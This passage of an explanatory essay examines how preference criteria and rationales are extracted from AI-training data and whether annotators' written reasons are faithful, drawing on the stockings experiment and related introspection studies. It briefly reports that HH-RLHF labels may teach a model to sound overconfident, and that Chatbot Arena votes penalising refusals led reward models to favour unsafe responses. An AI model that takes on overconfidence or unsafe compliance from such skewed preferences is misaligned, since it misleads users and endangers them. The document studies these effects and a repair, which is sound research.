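A rationale can also pass the check because it states the verdict. In Wang and colleagues' format, the teacher scores both images on four aspects, names a winner for each and adds a summary. If those fields remain when the teacher rereads the rationale, it can recover the preference from the named winners. The check would then reject rationales that ignore the hint or contradict themselves, but accept a consistent rationale with an invented reason.

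*C2* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2026) provides some evidence of how easily a model can find criteria for the opposite result. Tulu 3, a model with eight billion parameters, wrote 16 rubrics for each of 5,000 pairs without being told which response had won. In 4,903 of the pairs, at least one rubric led the same model to choose the winner and another led it to choose the loser. For 98% of the pairs, then, a filter that kept only rubrics leading to the labeled winner would have kept at least one, whichever response had that label. The share might be lower with a stronger model, because Tulu 3 is weak at applying rubrics and its choices are probably easy to change.

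### Writing towards a visible answer

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) study a similar problem in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*. Developers often have questions with good answers but no worked reasoning, so they show a model both and ask it to write the steps in between. The model may then justify the answer instead of deriving it. Peng and colleagues measure the answer's influence on the reasoning in three ways:

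- Lexical anchoring is about shared words. Take the content words of the answer that aren't already in the question, and give rarer words more weight. The score is the share of that weight that reappears in the reasoning.
- Trajectory anchoring is about the process of writing. At each token (a word or part of one), take the model's uncertainty about the next token when it can't see the answer, and subtract its uncertainty when it can. The score is the average difference over the whole reasoning.
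- Probabilistic anchoring is about how far the reasoning gives the answer away. It is the reduction in the model's surprise at the answer after reading the reasoning, divided by its surprise when it has read only the question. If surprise falls from 3 bits per token to 1.2, the score is (3 − 1.2) / 3 = 0.6.

An obvious remedy is to tell the model not to reveal the answer. Peng and colleagues compared a strongly worded instruction to this effect with a neutral instruction, using questions from LMArena. They also tested a two-stage remedy. The model first writes a skeleton of steps labelled with tags such as "plan" or "infer", describing each step without its result ("calculate the ratio", not "calculate 0.5"). It then writes the full reasoning from the skeleton. The model can see the answer during both stages. The scores below are on a common scale, and lower scores mean less dependence on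 the answer.

| Instruction | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Hide the answer | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Skeleton first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Telling the model to hide the answer reduced word overlap by 3% but raised trajectory anchoring by 11%. Peng and colleagues compare this to people who try not to think of a white bear and so keep thinking of it. This is plausible, but the scores show only that the answer guided the writing more, not how. The skeleton lowered all three scores by 22% to 30%.

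The skeleton also produced better training material, but Qwen3-8B still scored lower on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition than it had before training. Its score was 70.0% before training on reasoning of this kind, 33.3% after training on the neutral version, and 40.0% after training on the skeleton version. When a model specially trained to write skeletons produced the material, the score was 44.2%. Some of the drop probably occurred because the training questions contained little comparable mathematics.

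Peng and colleagues study reasoning traces rather than preference criteria, so applying their results to rubrics is an inference. It seems reasonable, because a rubric generator that knows the winner also writes towards a known result. OpenRubrics' ban on topic-specific details might work like the instruction to hide the answer, removing the winner's words but not its influence. But the ban also requires abstraction, as the skeleton does, and the experiment can't show which similarity matters more.

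Wang and colleagues select rationales for predictive sufficiency, meaning that the rationale makes the label easy to recover. This is close to selecting for high probabilistic anchoring. Peng and colleagues accept that valid reasoning must make its conclusion more predictable, but they treat a very high anchoring score as a warning that the reasoning merely encodes the answer. Predictive sufficiency alone therefore can't distinguish a good explanation from reasoning that just encodes the label.

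A better guide would be how much the rationale changes when the model doesn't know the label. The second term of Wang and colleagues' formula measures something like this. However, they keep the teacher's rationales fixed and reduce the difference by training the student, which doesn't see the label, to imitate them. The teacher's rationales therefore depend on the label as much as before. Even a rationale written without the label would describe how a model compares two responses, and the annotator may have compared them differently.

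### What the filters remove

Testing on held-out pairs is a stricter filter, since it removes criteria that fit their own pairs by luck. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) extracted criteria from samples of 1,000 pairs and tested them on 3,000 others. Auto-Rubric's criteria gave the highest accuracy of the six existing and new methods compared, at 68.7%. *PReMISE*'s own method at first favoured criteria on which the two responses often differ, such as length, even though the longer response may win only about half the time. Dropping criteria that didn't predict the winner often enough raised its accuracy from 65.0% to 68.6%. The same rule would keep length in any dataset where the better answers tend to be longer.

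Roy and colleagues also had a model write responses designed to score well on a criterion while violating its intent. These attempts succeeded least often against Auto-Rubric, but about 30% still worked. So a criterion can predict ordinary choices fairly well but fail when a response satisfies its wording and not its purpose. No annotator chose between these responses, so the test measures how the executor uses the criterion.

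Kawabata and Sugawara's filter targets harmful rubrics. The executor's margin m(r) is the log-probability it gives the winner minus the log-probability it gives the loser when it uses rubric r, and m₀ is its margin with no rubric. A rubric is helpful if m(r) > max(0, m₀) and misleading if m(r) < min(0, m₀). This improves on OpenRubrics' check because a rubric that has no effect no longer counts as helpful.

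A misleading rubric can make a judge less accurate than having no rubric. On 300 difficult pairs, Qwen3-8B chose correctly 61.0% of the time without a rubric, 74.7% with rubrics that GPT-5 had rated highly and 49.3% with rubrics that GPT-5 had rated poorly. Kawabata and Sugawara therefore train the model that applies the rubrics to recognize misleading ones and judge without them. Their system averaged 78.5% over four benchmarks, compared with 74.7% for a similar model that used no rubrics.

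But "misleading" means only that a rubric moves the executor away from the label. If a hurried annotator had picked the short, wrong tax answer, a rubric that rewards accuracy would probably count as misleading, even though accuracy is a sound criterion. The same rubric would count as helpful if the annotator had picked the correct answer because of its length, even though accuracy played no part in the choice.

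Another option is to write the criteria before anyone compares the responses. For *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had experts write rubrics from the instruction alone to prevent post hoc bias. One user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year". The experts' rubric requires the response to ask for the missing interest rate, while a model's rubric checks the arithmetic on a rate that the response made up. Across 1,147 pairs, DeepSeek-v3.2 matched the human choice 38.8% of the time without a rubric, 57.8% with rubrics it wrote itself and 84.9% with the experts' rubrics. The models also wrote their rubrics without knowing which response won, so this comparison doesn't show whether knowing that makes criteria worse.

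Experts who haven't seen the responses can't be rationalizing a particular choice, so the 84.9% is more impressive than a similar score from criteria fitted to the labels. Zhang and colleagues also deliberately included pairs in which the losing response was much longer or better formatted, and a preference for length or formatting can't explain those choices. Because of that selection, we can learn less from the result about pairs like the tax example, where the longer answer is also the correct one.

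## Annotators' written reasons compared with extracted criteria

In some datasets, annotators wrote a short note explaining each choice, so researchers can compare extracted criteria with these notes as well as with the labels. Movva and colleagues extract criteria without using the notes, then check whether the criteria agree with them. Bell and colleagues instead use the notes to write the criteria. Both approaches are limited by the quality of the notes.

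### Features found before the labels come in

Movva and colleagues use the labels only in the last of three steps, whereas Inverse Constitutional AI and most rubric generators start from them.

They first look for ways that paired responses differ. An embedding model converts each response into 1,536 numbers that represent its meaning, and a program subtracts one response's numbers from the other's. No single number corresponds to a recognizable quality, so they train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that has to rebuild these differences from a handful of features. The network has 32 features for each dataset, and about four are active (nonzero) in an average pair. Because it can use so few at once, each feature tends to represent a difference that recurs across the dataset, such as lists versus prose. A feature's value is positive when Response A has more of it and negative when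 Response B does.

Next, they have GPT-5 describe each feature in words. It reads five pairs in which the feature is strong and, without seeing which response won, writes a phrase for how the two responses differ. A second model applies the phrase to 300 other pairs. If that model's answers don't correlate with the feature's values more than expected by chance, they discard the feature.

Only then do they bring in the labels. For each feature j they fit a logistic regression:

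P(annotator prefers A) = σ(α + βⱼzⱼ + γℓ)

Here zⱼ is the value of the feature, ℓ is the difference in word count, and α, βⱼ and γ are fitted to the data. The coefficient βⱼ measures how the choice varies with the feature when the difference in length stays the same. In Community Alignment, a dataset of conversations about values and everyday advice, the average coefficient for writing in prose instead of lists is −0.37. One standard deviation more of this feature multiplies the odds of winning by e^(−0.37), or about 0.69, which would lower a 50% chance of winning to about 41%.

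An advantage of this order is that the model describing the features isn't given the label, so its descriptions can't be rationalizations of it. The regression also controls for length, which would have helped with the tax pair, but not for any other rival explanation. Because each feature gets its own regression, a feature that usually accompanies the true cause will be credited with some of its effect. Movva and colleagues also filter out prompts with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding questions, so accuracy is less likely to appear among the features. The filter would probably remove the tax question too.

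To measure how much the features capture, they used all the features together to predict the labels. They report the AUC, the probability that a model scores a random pair that A won higher than a random pair that B won. Guessing gives 0.5. Over five datasets, the features averaged 0.672, and a reward model that read the full text averaged 0.766. By their calculation, the features achieve about two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing.

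That average combines very different results, including 93% on Chatbot Arena but only 30% on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of choices between more and less helpful or harmless answers. The list of features therefore leaves out most of what predicts the choices in HH-RLHF, regardless of whether the listed features cause those choices. The method still compares well with Inverse Constitutional AI, an older method. Movva and colleagues took the top ten features from each method on each of five datasets. With length controlled, 43 of their 50 features significantly predicted the choices, compared with 28 of 50 for Inverse Constitutional AI.

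### Matching features to explanations

In Community Alignment, annotators chose the best of four responses, and some explained their choice in writing. The autoencoder had no access to these explanations. Movva and colleagues sampled 5,000 pairs and asked GPT-5 whether each explanation mentioned any of the pair's four active features. At least one feature matched in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features.

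Some examples show what counted as a match.

| What the annotator wrote, in short | Most active feature | Match? |
|---|---|---|
| The list format made the bike route easier to follow | Presents information as an itemized list | Yes |
| The tips for booking a flight were practical | Answers directly with concrete, practical suggestions | Yes |
| This plot outline was the most structured | Centres on time and time management | No |
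| The restaurant used organic, locally sourced ingredients | Uses culturally specific or international framing | No |

The result suggests that the features aren't just quirks of the embeddings. They often correspond to things people mention unprompted, and with 5,000 pairs, the gap between 60% and 33% isn't due to chance.

The 60% is less impressive than it looks because only one of the four features has to match. If each feature matched independently, an active feature would need to match only about 21% of the time to produce that rate, and an inactive one about 10% of the time to produce the 33.3% chance rate. The chance rate is high partly because some features, such as "concrete, practical suggestions", are general enough to match many explanations of why an answer was helpful. The usual correction for guessing, (60.4 − 33.3) / (100 − 33.3), leaves about 41%. That may be too harsh, because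 the autoencoder keeps only about four differences per pair and can drop the one the annotator noticed.

A language model also judged the matches, and it was instructed to ignore direction. For example, it was to count a match if the feature was "does not discuss AI" and the annotator wrote that they liked the discussion of AI. The test therefore checks whether the explanation and the feature share a subject, but not whether the annotator prefers, say, lists or prose. The sign of each feature would have allowed a stricter comparison.

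A more basic problem is that the active features describe how the responses differ, regardless of which one the annotator chose. An annotator who rationalizes also names a difference between the responses. If the annotator in the tax example picked Response B for its position on the screen and then wrote that it was more detailed, the explanation would match an active feature about detail, even though detail played no part in the choice. The inactive features are a poor control for this because the two responses hardly differ on them, so almost anyone's description of the responses would match the active features more often.

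A better control would be to show the same responses and labels to people who hadn't made the choices and ask them to explain those choices. If their explanations matched the extracted criteria just as often, the original annotators' matches wouldn't be evidence that they knew their own reasons. It would also help to know whether annotators mention active features more often when those features predict choices.

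The explanations that didn't match are not strong evidence against the features either. Many were brief, and people are often poor at describing how they reached a judgment, as Movva and colleagues point out. In the plot example, the response divided a 20-minute film into timed parts, so "structured" and "time management" may describe the same text. If the annotator was right about structure, a criterion about time management would have predicted this choice but not a preference for a well-structured recipe.

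Three outside machine-learning researchers also reviewed 47 of the predictive features. They found all 47 interpretable and 41 helpful for understanding what people prefer. But they were judging whether the features made sense, so their reviews are evidence only that the features are plausible.

### Features that matter even if nobody chose by them

In Community Alignment, responses that emphasized environmental sustainability won 34 percentage points less often, with length held constant. The criterion extracted from this pattern would be to avoid the subject. But about 75% of the annotators described their politics as centre or left-leaning, so hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation.

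Movva and colleagues looked at the pairs and found that sustainability usually had little to do with the request. One user wanted outfit ideas for a formal event, and the losing response recommended renting or buying second-hand. Another wanted help building a first website, and the losing response opened with the environmental impact of web hosting. Although "avoid sustainability" predicts the annotators' choices, they probably rejected these responses because they strayed from the request.

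Developers should still take the pattern seriously, because a reward model trained on these pairs gets the labels without the annotators' reasons and may learn to lower the score of any response that mentions sustainability. It could then penalize a good answer to someone who asks how to reduce their carbon emissions. This is why Movva and colleagues say a feature doesn't have to be causal for a model to learn it. HH-RLHF carries a similar risk. Its annotators tended to choose direct answers over uncertain answers and clarifying questions, so a model may learn to sound confident when it shouldn't.

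Movva and colleagues' experiment with Chatbot Arena data shows how much such a feature can matter. Refusals won 31 percentage points less often, and in the pairs where this feature was strongest, the other response was often unsafe. They trained one reward model on the original data and others after reversing the labels on up to 1,000 of these pairs. Accuracy on the safety questions of the RewardBench 2 benchmark rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (random guessing would score 25%). Scores on the other questions stayed within the margin of error.

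This is causal evidence about the reward model, since changing the labels changed what it learned. It doesn't show why the voters chose as they did. They may have wanted the unsafe content, disliked being lectured, or been testing what the models would do. The developer can repair the training data without knowing which of these reasons applied.

Justifying a criterion as what people want is harder, and a pattern across a dataset may not hold for each person in it. Prose instead of lists was the least popular feature in Community Alignment, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of annotators preferred prose. The criterion "prefer lists" summarizes the dataset fairly but is wrong for those annotators. A written reason at least comes from one person and concerns one choice.

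### How annotators wrote the HelpSteer2 reasons

The best-known source of annotators' written reasons is HelpSteer2, a dataset from the chip company Nvidia. Three to five annotators independently compared each pair of responses (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024, *HelpSteer2-Preference*). They first rated each response on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Then they chose the better response, said whether it was slightly better, better or much better, and justified the choice in writing.

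An annotator therefore wrote the justification after rating both responses. One advantage of this order is that someone who has just rated two answers for correctness has at least thought about correctness. The ratings also can't have been made to justify a later choice, although an early favourite may have influenced them. But the rating categories also give annotators words to use in their justifications. Bell and colleagues quote one HelpSteer2 justification organized under the headings "Helpfulness" and "Clarity", much like the rating form.

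The guidelines also ranked what annotators should value, with instruction following first, then correctness, formatting and clarity. When these conflicted, annotators were to favour whichever ranked higher. An annotator who followed the ranking could write "Response 2 is better because it follows the instructions" as a faithful explanation, though the preference behind it would partly be Nvidia's. Another annotator might choose on impulse and then write the same sentence because it was what the company wanted to read.

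*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) includes the guidelines for a successor dataset, which are fuller than the earlier ones and build on them. Justifications had to be 10 to 50 words long, open with a set sentence stating which response was better and by how much, and avoid phrases such as "I think that". The preference also had to agree with the helpfulness ratings. If two responses seemed tied, annotators were to lean towards the shorter one. "More concise" would then be the true reason for the choice, but it would be a mistake to extract "people prefer concise answers" from it, because the reason came from a tie-breaking rule.

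Annotators' justifications seem to reflect their instructions. Annotators judging code had to check whether programs contained enough explanatory comments, and 38.0% of their justifications used a word about length or detail, compared with 31.3% for general prompts. Wang, Zeng and colleagues think the guidelines probably caused this difference. That's reasonable, though answers containing code also differ from other answers in ways that might lead annotators to mention length or detail.

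Annotators also had to justify choices they may hardly have cared about. HelpSteer2 had no option for a tie, because Wang, Bukharin and colleagues wanted people to look harder for small differences. Annotators could avoid choosing only by marking both responses invalid. Where two responses had received the same helpfulness score, the annotators collectively favoured one of them in 45.5% of pairs. In the rest, their preferences roughly cancelled out, yet each annotator still had to choose a response and give a reason. Some may have had a real preference that the others didn't share, while some may have come up with a reason because they were required to give one.

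The second response also won slightly more often than the first (41.6% to 36.5%). Stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or reading a response last may have made it more persuasive. Annotators' written reasons are unlikely to show which explanation is correct, because annotators influenced by the order would probably not have noticed.

### The flurk in the glooben

Bell and colleagues use the "flurk in my glooben" pair from this dataset to argue for written reasons. The annotator rated the longer answer, Response 2, slightly better and cited its tone, while the label alone would suggest a preference for detail. Response 2 opens with a stock sentence about respectful and ethical conversation, then asks what the two nonsense words mean.

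The two explanations lead to different predictions. A third response might have read, "I'd love to help with your glooben! What's a flurk?" It is shorter than Response 2 and explains less, but it is friendlier. An annotator who preferred detail would choose Response 2, while one who preferred a considerate tone would probably choose the third response. Showing the annotator this response would have tested the note, but HelpSteer2 has only two responses to each prompt.

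There is some reason to take the note at face value. Tone isn't one of the four priorities in the guidelines, so the annotator had no obvious incentive to mention it. The complaint about being asked to rephrase in English also refers to specific words in Response 1. The claim that Response 2 suits the playfulness of the prompt is less convincing, because its opening sentence is stiff. The annotator also marked only a slight preference, on a form that didn't allow ties, and may have found better reasons for it while writing.

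Even so, the note gives a reason to consider tone, which the label alone doesn't.

### From written reasons to a constitution

Grounded Constitutional AI (GCAI), the method that Bell and colleagues propose, turns such notes into principles. GPT-4.1 mini rewrites each justification as one or more general rules. A program groups similar rules, and a larger model summarizes the five most central rules in each group. The summaries then face much the same test against the labels as in Inverse Constitutional AI, but with a different score:

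correct predictions / (relevant pairs + 9)

Adding 9 to the number of relevant pairs in the denominator penalizes principles that seldom apply. A principle that is right in all 11 of its relevant pairs scores 11/20, or 55%. One that is right in 60 of 91 relevant pairs scores 60/100, or 60%, and ranks higher.

The annotators' reasons therefore supply the candidate principles, and the method keeps those that best predict preferences. A reason that explained a few choices can be dropped in favor of a principle that only correlates with many. The flurk annotator's reason is vulnerable to this, since words about tone appear in only 3.6% of the HelpSteer2 records that Bell and colleagues searched. A principle about detail is much more likely to be kept.

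Five of the ten principles in the final constitution come from this process. The other five come from PRISM, whose participants described, before talking to any model, how they thought AI systems should behave. Bell and colleagues call these general principles and add them because some concerns rarely arise when people compare ordinary answers. For example, it is hard to learn much about people's attitudes to dangerous advice from pairs in which neither response gives any.

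Fifty-one people then compared the ten GCAI principles with ten from Inverse Constitutional AI. Forty-one (80%) preferred the GCAI constitution for themselves, and 40 preferred it for governing AI across the United States. On moral grounding, 43 rated the GCAI constitution higher and two rated the Inverse Constitutional AI one higher.

This is good evidence that people like the GCAI constitution more, but it doesn't test whether the principles explain the HelpSteer2 choices. The 51 participants hadn't made those choices. They were deciding which rules they would want an AI system to follow, and a rule can be attractive without having influenced anyone. If annotators had picked tax answers purely by length, "prefer the longer answer" would be the faithful explanation and "provide accurate information" would win the survey. (The survey of single principles did include a quality called "faithfulness",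 but there it meant that a principle is hard to twist away from its original purpose.)

The general principles also confound the comparison. Inverse Constitutional AI used only HelpSteer2, a dataset from which Nvidia had excluded unsafe material. Its list is mostly about style and thoroughness, with entries such as "Provide a detailed, well-explained answer". The GCAI list includes avoiding false or harmful information and acting without bias. Participants explained their two overall preferences in writing, and all 70 of the explanations that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness favoured GCAI. The participants who wrote them may well have preferred the PRISM half of the list, which was not based on annotators' reasons for their choices.

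A fairer test would compare the five principles drawn from written justifications with five from Inverse Constitutional AI on how well each set predicts new choices and matches reasons that neither method used.

Ratings of single principles add to the doubt. Another 50 people each rated six principles, three from each list, without seeing the full lists. They rated how far they agreed with each principle personally and for governing AI, along with seven other qualities. The Inverse Constitutional AI principles averaged slightly higher on every measure, but the difference was significant only for fairness.

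Bell and colleagues conclude that a constitution is more than the sum of its parts. Repetition among the principles may be a simpler explanation. Several of the Inverse Constitutional AI principles ask for clear, detailed or elaborated answers in slightly different words. Each sounds sensible alone, but ten of them together leave a lot out. Participants who saw only single principles couldn't notice the repetition or the gaps.

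Bell and colleagues accept that several constitutions could still explain the same data equally well, but believe that written justifications bring theirs closer to the principles annotators used. This is plausible if the justifications are mostly accurate. But if annotators often wrote what the guidelines led them to write, a constitution built from their justifications would explain their choices poorly, even though it summarized the justifications faithfully.

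### Using reasons to predict other choices

One way to test whether annotators' written or spoken reasons contain real information is to check whether they help predict the same person's other choices. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) did this with 32 trained annotators and collected 4,200 new judgments on conversations from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, with "neutral" as a third option. Software recorded the annotators' clicks and other actions while they judged the pairs. Afterwards, they watched replays of their sessions and talked through their reasoning.

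He and colleagues then gave a language model one to eight of a person's past judgments and asked it to predict that person's judgment on a pair from outside the set the examples came from. Some versions included the recorded actions, the spoken reasons or both. The table shows how often the predictions were right, averaged over four models. Random guessing would be right 33.3% of the time.

| What the model received | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
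|---|---|---|
| No examples from the person | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Past judgments | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Past judgments and recorded actions | 45.7% | 49.2% |
| Past judgments and spoken reasons | 50.5% | 53.7% |
| Past judgments, actions and reasons | 46.9% | 51.0% |

Adding annotators' reasons to their past judgments raised accuracy by 1.6 percentage points for harmlessness and 3.6 for helpfulness. The best overall setup, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight examples and their reasons, reached 58.1% and 55.8% respectively. This is modest evidence that the reasons people give have something to do with how they judge, since unrelated reasons shouldn't improve accuracy.

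Averaged over all the setups, the predictions were still not significantly better than always predicting the annotator's most common answer. When an annotator disagreed with the majority, which is where individual reasons should matter most, the model chose the annotator's answer about 36% of the time, little better than picking one of the three options at random.

An earlier experiment with the HelpSteer2 justifications had the opposite result. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained a model to write a justification and then name the winner. It scored 88.1% on the RewardBench benchmark, while the same model trained only to name the winner scored 90.0%. They suggest that a model can learn why one response is better more effectively by working it out itself than by imitating human explanations. The two results are compatible because the HelpSteer2 model had to produce its own reasons and predict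 labels that came from other sources, whereas the PersonaJudge models could read what a particular person had said and were predicting that person's choices.

An annotator's stated reason can help a model predict their choices without being the true reason for them. For example, an annotator might always pick the longer answer and always praise its accuracy. Because accurate answers are often longer, this account would improve the model's predictions even though it is a rationalization. He and colleagues acknowledge that the spoken reports may partly rationalize the original decisions, even though the replays helped people remember what they had done.

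Giving the model examples from other annotators made its predictions worse by 2.8 points for harmlessness and 4.4 for helpfulness, but this changed the past judgments as well as any reasons attached to them. To isolate the reasons, researchers could keep a person's judgments and replace only their explanations with ones a language model wrote to fit the same labels. If the substitutes helped just as much, the benefit would come from having any sensible explanation in the prompt, not from what annotators know about their own choices.

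## The stockings experiment: reasons people give for their choices

In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people who explain a choice often know no more about its causes than an onlooker would. If that is true of annotators, their written reasons are weaker evidence than they seem, and matching those reasons adds little support for extracted criteria. The best-known example is a small experiment with stockings, on which Bortolotti modeled the three imagined shoppers.

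### Four identical pairs

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) report asking 52 passers-by to compare four pairs of nylon stockings, laid out in a row, in what looked like a consumer survey. Each person said which pair was the best quality and then explained the choice. The pairs were identical, but people chose the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost.

Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani, in *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*, give the percentages from a fuller account that Wilson and Nisbett published in 1978. From left to right, the pairs received 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of the choices, which for 52 people works out to 6, 9, 16 and 21 choices. If people had been equally likely to choose each pair, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.4% of the time.

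No shopper mentioned the stockings' position as a reason for their choice. When the interviewer asked directly whether position might have affected it, virtually everyone said no, usually with a worried glance. Nisbett and Wilson concede that some people may have denied it to avoid looking silly. But for that to explain the denials, many shoppers would have had to notice the influence of position, which seems unlikely.

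In another experiment, 81 students memorized word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name, among other things, a detergent. The word pairs doubled the frequency of the intended answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. Students could recall nearly all the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. They said instead that their mother used Tide or that they liked the box. Some of these explanations may have been right, since about half of the students who gave an intended answer would presumably have given it without the word pairs.

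People also credited things that had no effect. Students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. The omission made no detectable difference to the passage's emotional impact, but 86% of the students who had read the description said it had increased the impact.

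An experiment with a college teacher resembles annotation more closely. Students watched him give an interview in either a warm or a cold manner. His accent and appearance were the same in both, but students who saw the cold version were much more likely to find them irritating. These students said his accent and appearance had made them like him less, although the experiment showed that their dislike of him had lowered their opinion of both. An annotator who dislikes a response might likewise rate its tone and clarity lower, then cite them as the reasons for rejecting it.

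Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong about what influenced them, so these experiments can't show how often people are wrong in general. They add that their own predictions of these influences were no better than the participants' reports.

### Reports based on shared theories

According to Nisbett and Wilson, people usually explain a choice by judging which causes would plausibly produce such a choice, rather than by remembering how they made it. Nisbett and Wilson call the beliefs behind these judgments a priori causal theories. Some are explicit rules, as when a driver says "I stopped because the light started to change". Others are assumptions people pick up from their culture or from watching themselves. When people have no such theory, they look for a cause that resembles the effect in meaning.

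Someone who enjoyed a party may say it was because they liked the people there. Nisbett and Wilson suspect that this person simply asked themselves why people generally enjoy parties, then checked that the people they most dislike weren't there.

An explanation produced this way is right whenever the theory fits the case. If a stranger hits someone, the victim will dislike the stranger and correctly say why. Nisbett and Wilson expect people to be accurate when the real cause is plausible and easy to notice, and there are few other plausible causes. They expect people to be wrong about the effects of position, order and contrast with the previous item, because these seem too trivial to affect a judgment of quality. They also expect explanations to become more stereotyped as people forget what was in front of them.

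This would explain how an annotator who checked the tax law and one who was impressed by four paragraphs could both write "B was more accurate". If both use the same theory to explain themselves, a reader can't tell from their wording or confidence which explanation is true.

### Observers who never made the judgment

Researchers can test this thesis by asking outsiders to explain the same judgments. Johansson et al. (2006) explain the logic in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, a paper connected with research on choice blindness. If people consistently explain their own judgments more accurately than observers who have only a general description, they must have some private source of information. Otherwise, there is no need to assume one.

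Nisbett and Nancy Bellows ran this test with a fictional applicant for a job at a crisis centre. Participants read a long file on her, and the experimenters varied five things: whether she was attractive, had excellent grades, had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, had been in a car accident, and whether the participant expected to meet her. Participants rated how much they liked her and how sympathetic, flexible and intelligent she seemed, then said how each factor had affected each rating. Observers, who never saw the file, answered general questions, such as how knowing that someone was attractive would affect how much they liked that person.

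Because the experimenters had varied the factors themselves, they could calculate each one's actual effect. The table gives the correlations.

| Judgment | Participants' reports and observers' predictions | Participants' reports and actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |

Participants explained their intelligence ratings very well, but observers did too, with a correlation of 0.98. Nisbett and Wilson attribute this to our culture's clear ideas about what should count as a sign of intelligence. On the other judgments, participants and observers were about equally inaccurate but largely agreed with each other. It's impossible to tell from the first column of figures alone which explanations were true.

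These correlations are imprecise because each compares averages for only five factors. If we treat those five as a sample of possible influences, the 95% confidence interval for the sympathy correlation of 0.14 runs from about −0.85 to 0.91. The experiment therefore gives little reason to believe that participants' accuracy on sympathy was close to zero.

Smith and Miller (1978), in *Limits on perception of cognitive processes*, argue that Nisbett and Wilson used inappropriate statistical tests. Smith and Miller reanalysed the job-applicant experiment and found clear evidence that participants did have access to their mental processes.

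Averages could hide such access. Suppose the spilled coffee made half the participants like the applicant more and half like the applicant less, and each correctly reported their own reaction. The average effect and the average report would both be about zero. Observers who guessed that coffee doesn't matter would look just as accurate, though they couldn't have said how any particular person reacted. Each participant read only one version of the file, so nobody could measure the effect of the coffee on an individual.

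Smith and Miller also object, with some justification, that Nisbett and Wilson state their thesis in a form that no evidence could refute. Nisbett and Wilson treat a wrong explanation as evidence that people lack access to their mental processes, but attribute a right one to a theory that happened to be correct. The comparison with observers could count against the thesis if participants gave more accurate explanations than observers did. But Nisbett and Wilson allow for that too, by saying that participants may know more facts about themselves, such as what they were paying attention to.

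Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, cite three later studies in which people predicted or explained their own responses more accurately than observers did, so the claim that observers always do as well is too strong. Smith and Miller advised asking under what conditions people have access to the causes of their choices. That question is more useful for judging annotators' notes than whether people have such access at all.

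### Was position the cause?

Newell and Shanks also question the stockings experiment, using an argument they credit to Smith and Miller. Shoppers tend to examine items one at a time, and in this study they went from left to right. If they prefer each new pair as long as it seems no worse than the previous one, they will end up with the rightmost pair, but they will have chosen it by comparing quality. They would then be correct to say that they based their choice on quality and to deny that they based it on position. Newell and Shanks compare this to someone who views apartments from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one, since nobody would say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced that decision.

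If shoppers had followed this rule strictly, they would all have chosen the rightmost pair, but only 40% did. A looser rule fits better. Suppose shoppers keep a favourite as they go along, and each new pair is so similar to it that they are equally likely to switch or stay. They choose the last pair if they switch at the final step, which has a probability of ½. They choose the third if they switch to it and then stay, which has a probability of ¼. Choosing the second takes one switch and two stays, and choosing the first takes three stays, so each has a probability of ⅛.

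| | Leftmost | Second | Third | Rightmost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser rule | 12.5% | 12.5% | 25% | 50% |
| Actual choices | 12% | 17% | 31% | 40% |

With only 52 people, differences of this size could easily be due to chance. The match shows that shoppers could have made these choices without any preference for the right-hand side, though it doesn't prove that they used this rule. With two options, the same rule gives each a 50% chance, so it can't explain why the second response won slightly more often in HelpSteer2.

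Nisbett and Wilson didn't ask the shoppers how they had compared the pairs, so their data can't show whether the shoppers were more like Bortolotti's Sylvia, who chose her stockings because she believed they were the brightest, or Roberto, who was unaware of what had influenced him. Newell and Shanks say that a good test of awareness should ask about the information that directly led to the choice. It should also come soon after the choice, provide the cues that were present at the time, and be free of influences such as wanting to look sensible. In their view, the question about position failed the first requirement because position was at most an indirect cause.

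That defends the shoppers' honesty more than the usefulness of their explanations. Since the four pairs were identical, quality can't explain why anyone chose the rightmost one. In *Restrictive and dynamic conceptions of the unconscious*, Ingram and Prochownik (2014) call the distinction between direct and indirect causes a weak point in Newell and Shanks's argument, and say the distinction doesn't eliminate unconscious influences. Sher and Winkielman (2014) accept that poor measures of awareness have limited the evidence for such influences, but think Newell and Shanks understate that evidence.

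In annotation, the indirect cause of a choice can matter more than the direct one. Suppose an annotator chooses the long tax answer because it seems more accurate, and it seems more accurate because it is long. The annotator's note, "It seemed more accurate," is a true report of the thought that led to the choice. But an equally accurate answer of two sentences might not have seemed as accurate, and a developer who relied on the note would expect the short answer to do just as well.

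*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a more recent defence of introspection, has the same limitation. It argues that sceptics look for the causes of a decision process when introspection could only reveal the process itself, and that they confuse introspection with reasoning and with looking back. This may be right about introspection, but an annotator writing a justification is looking back on a decision, and researchers who read it usually want to know the causes.

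The position effect varies by setting. Nakajima and colleagues describe an American supermarket study in which shoppers favoured the middle of the shelf, and a study of athletic socks in which people favoured the right only when short of time. In their own study of three Japanese supermarkets, the effect was much weaker than for the stockings, with customers choosing from four rows of the same product taking 29% from the rightmost row and 21% from the leftmost.

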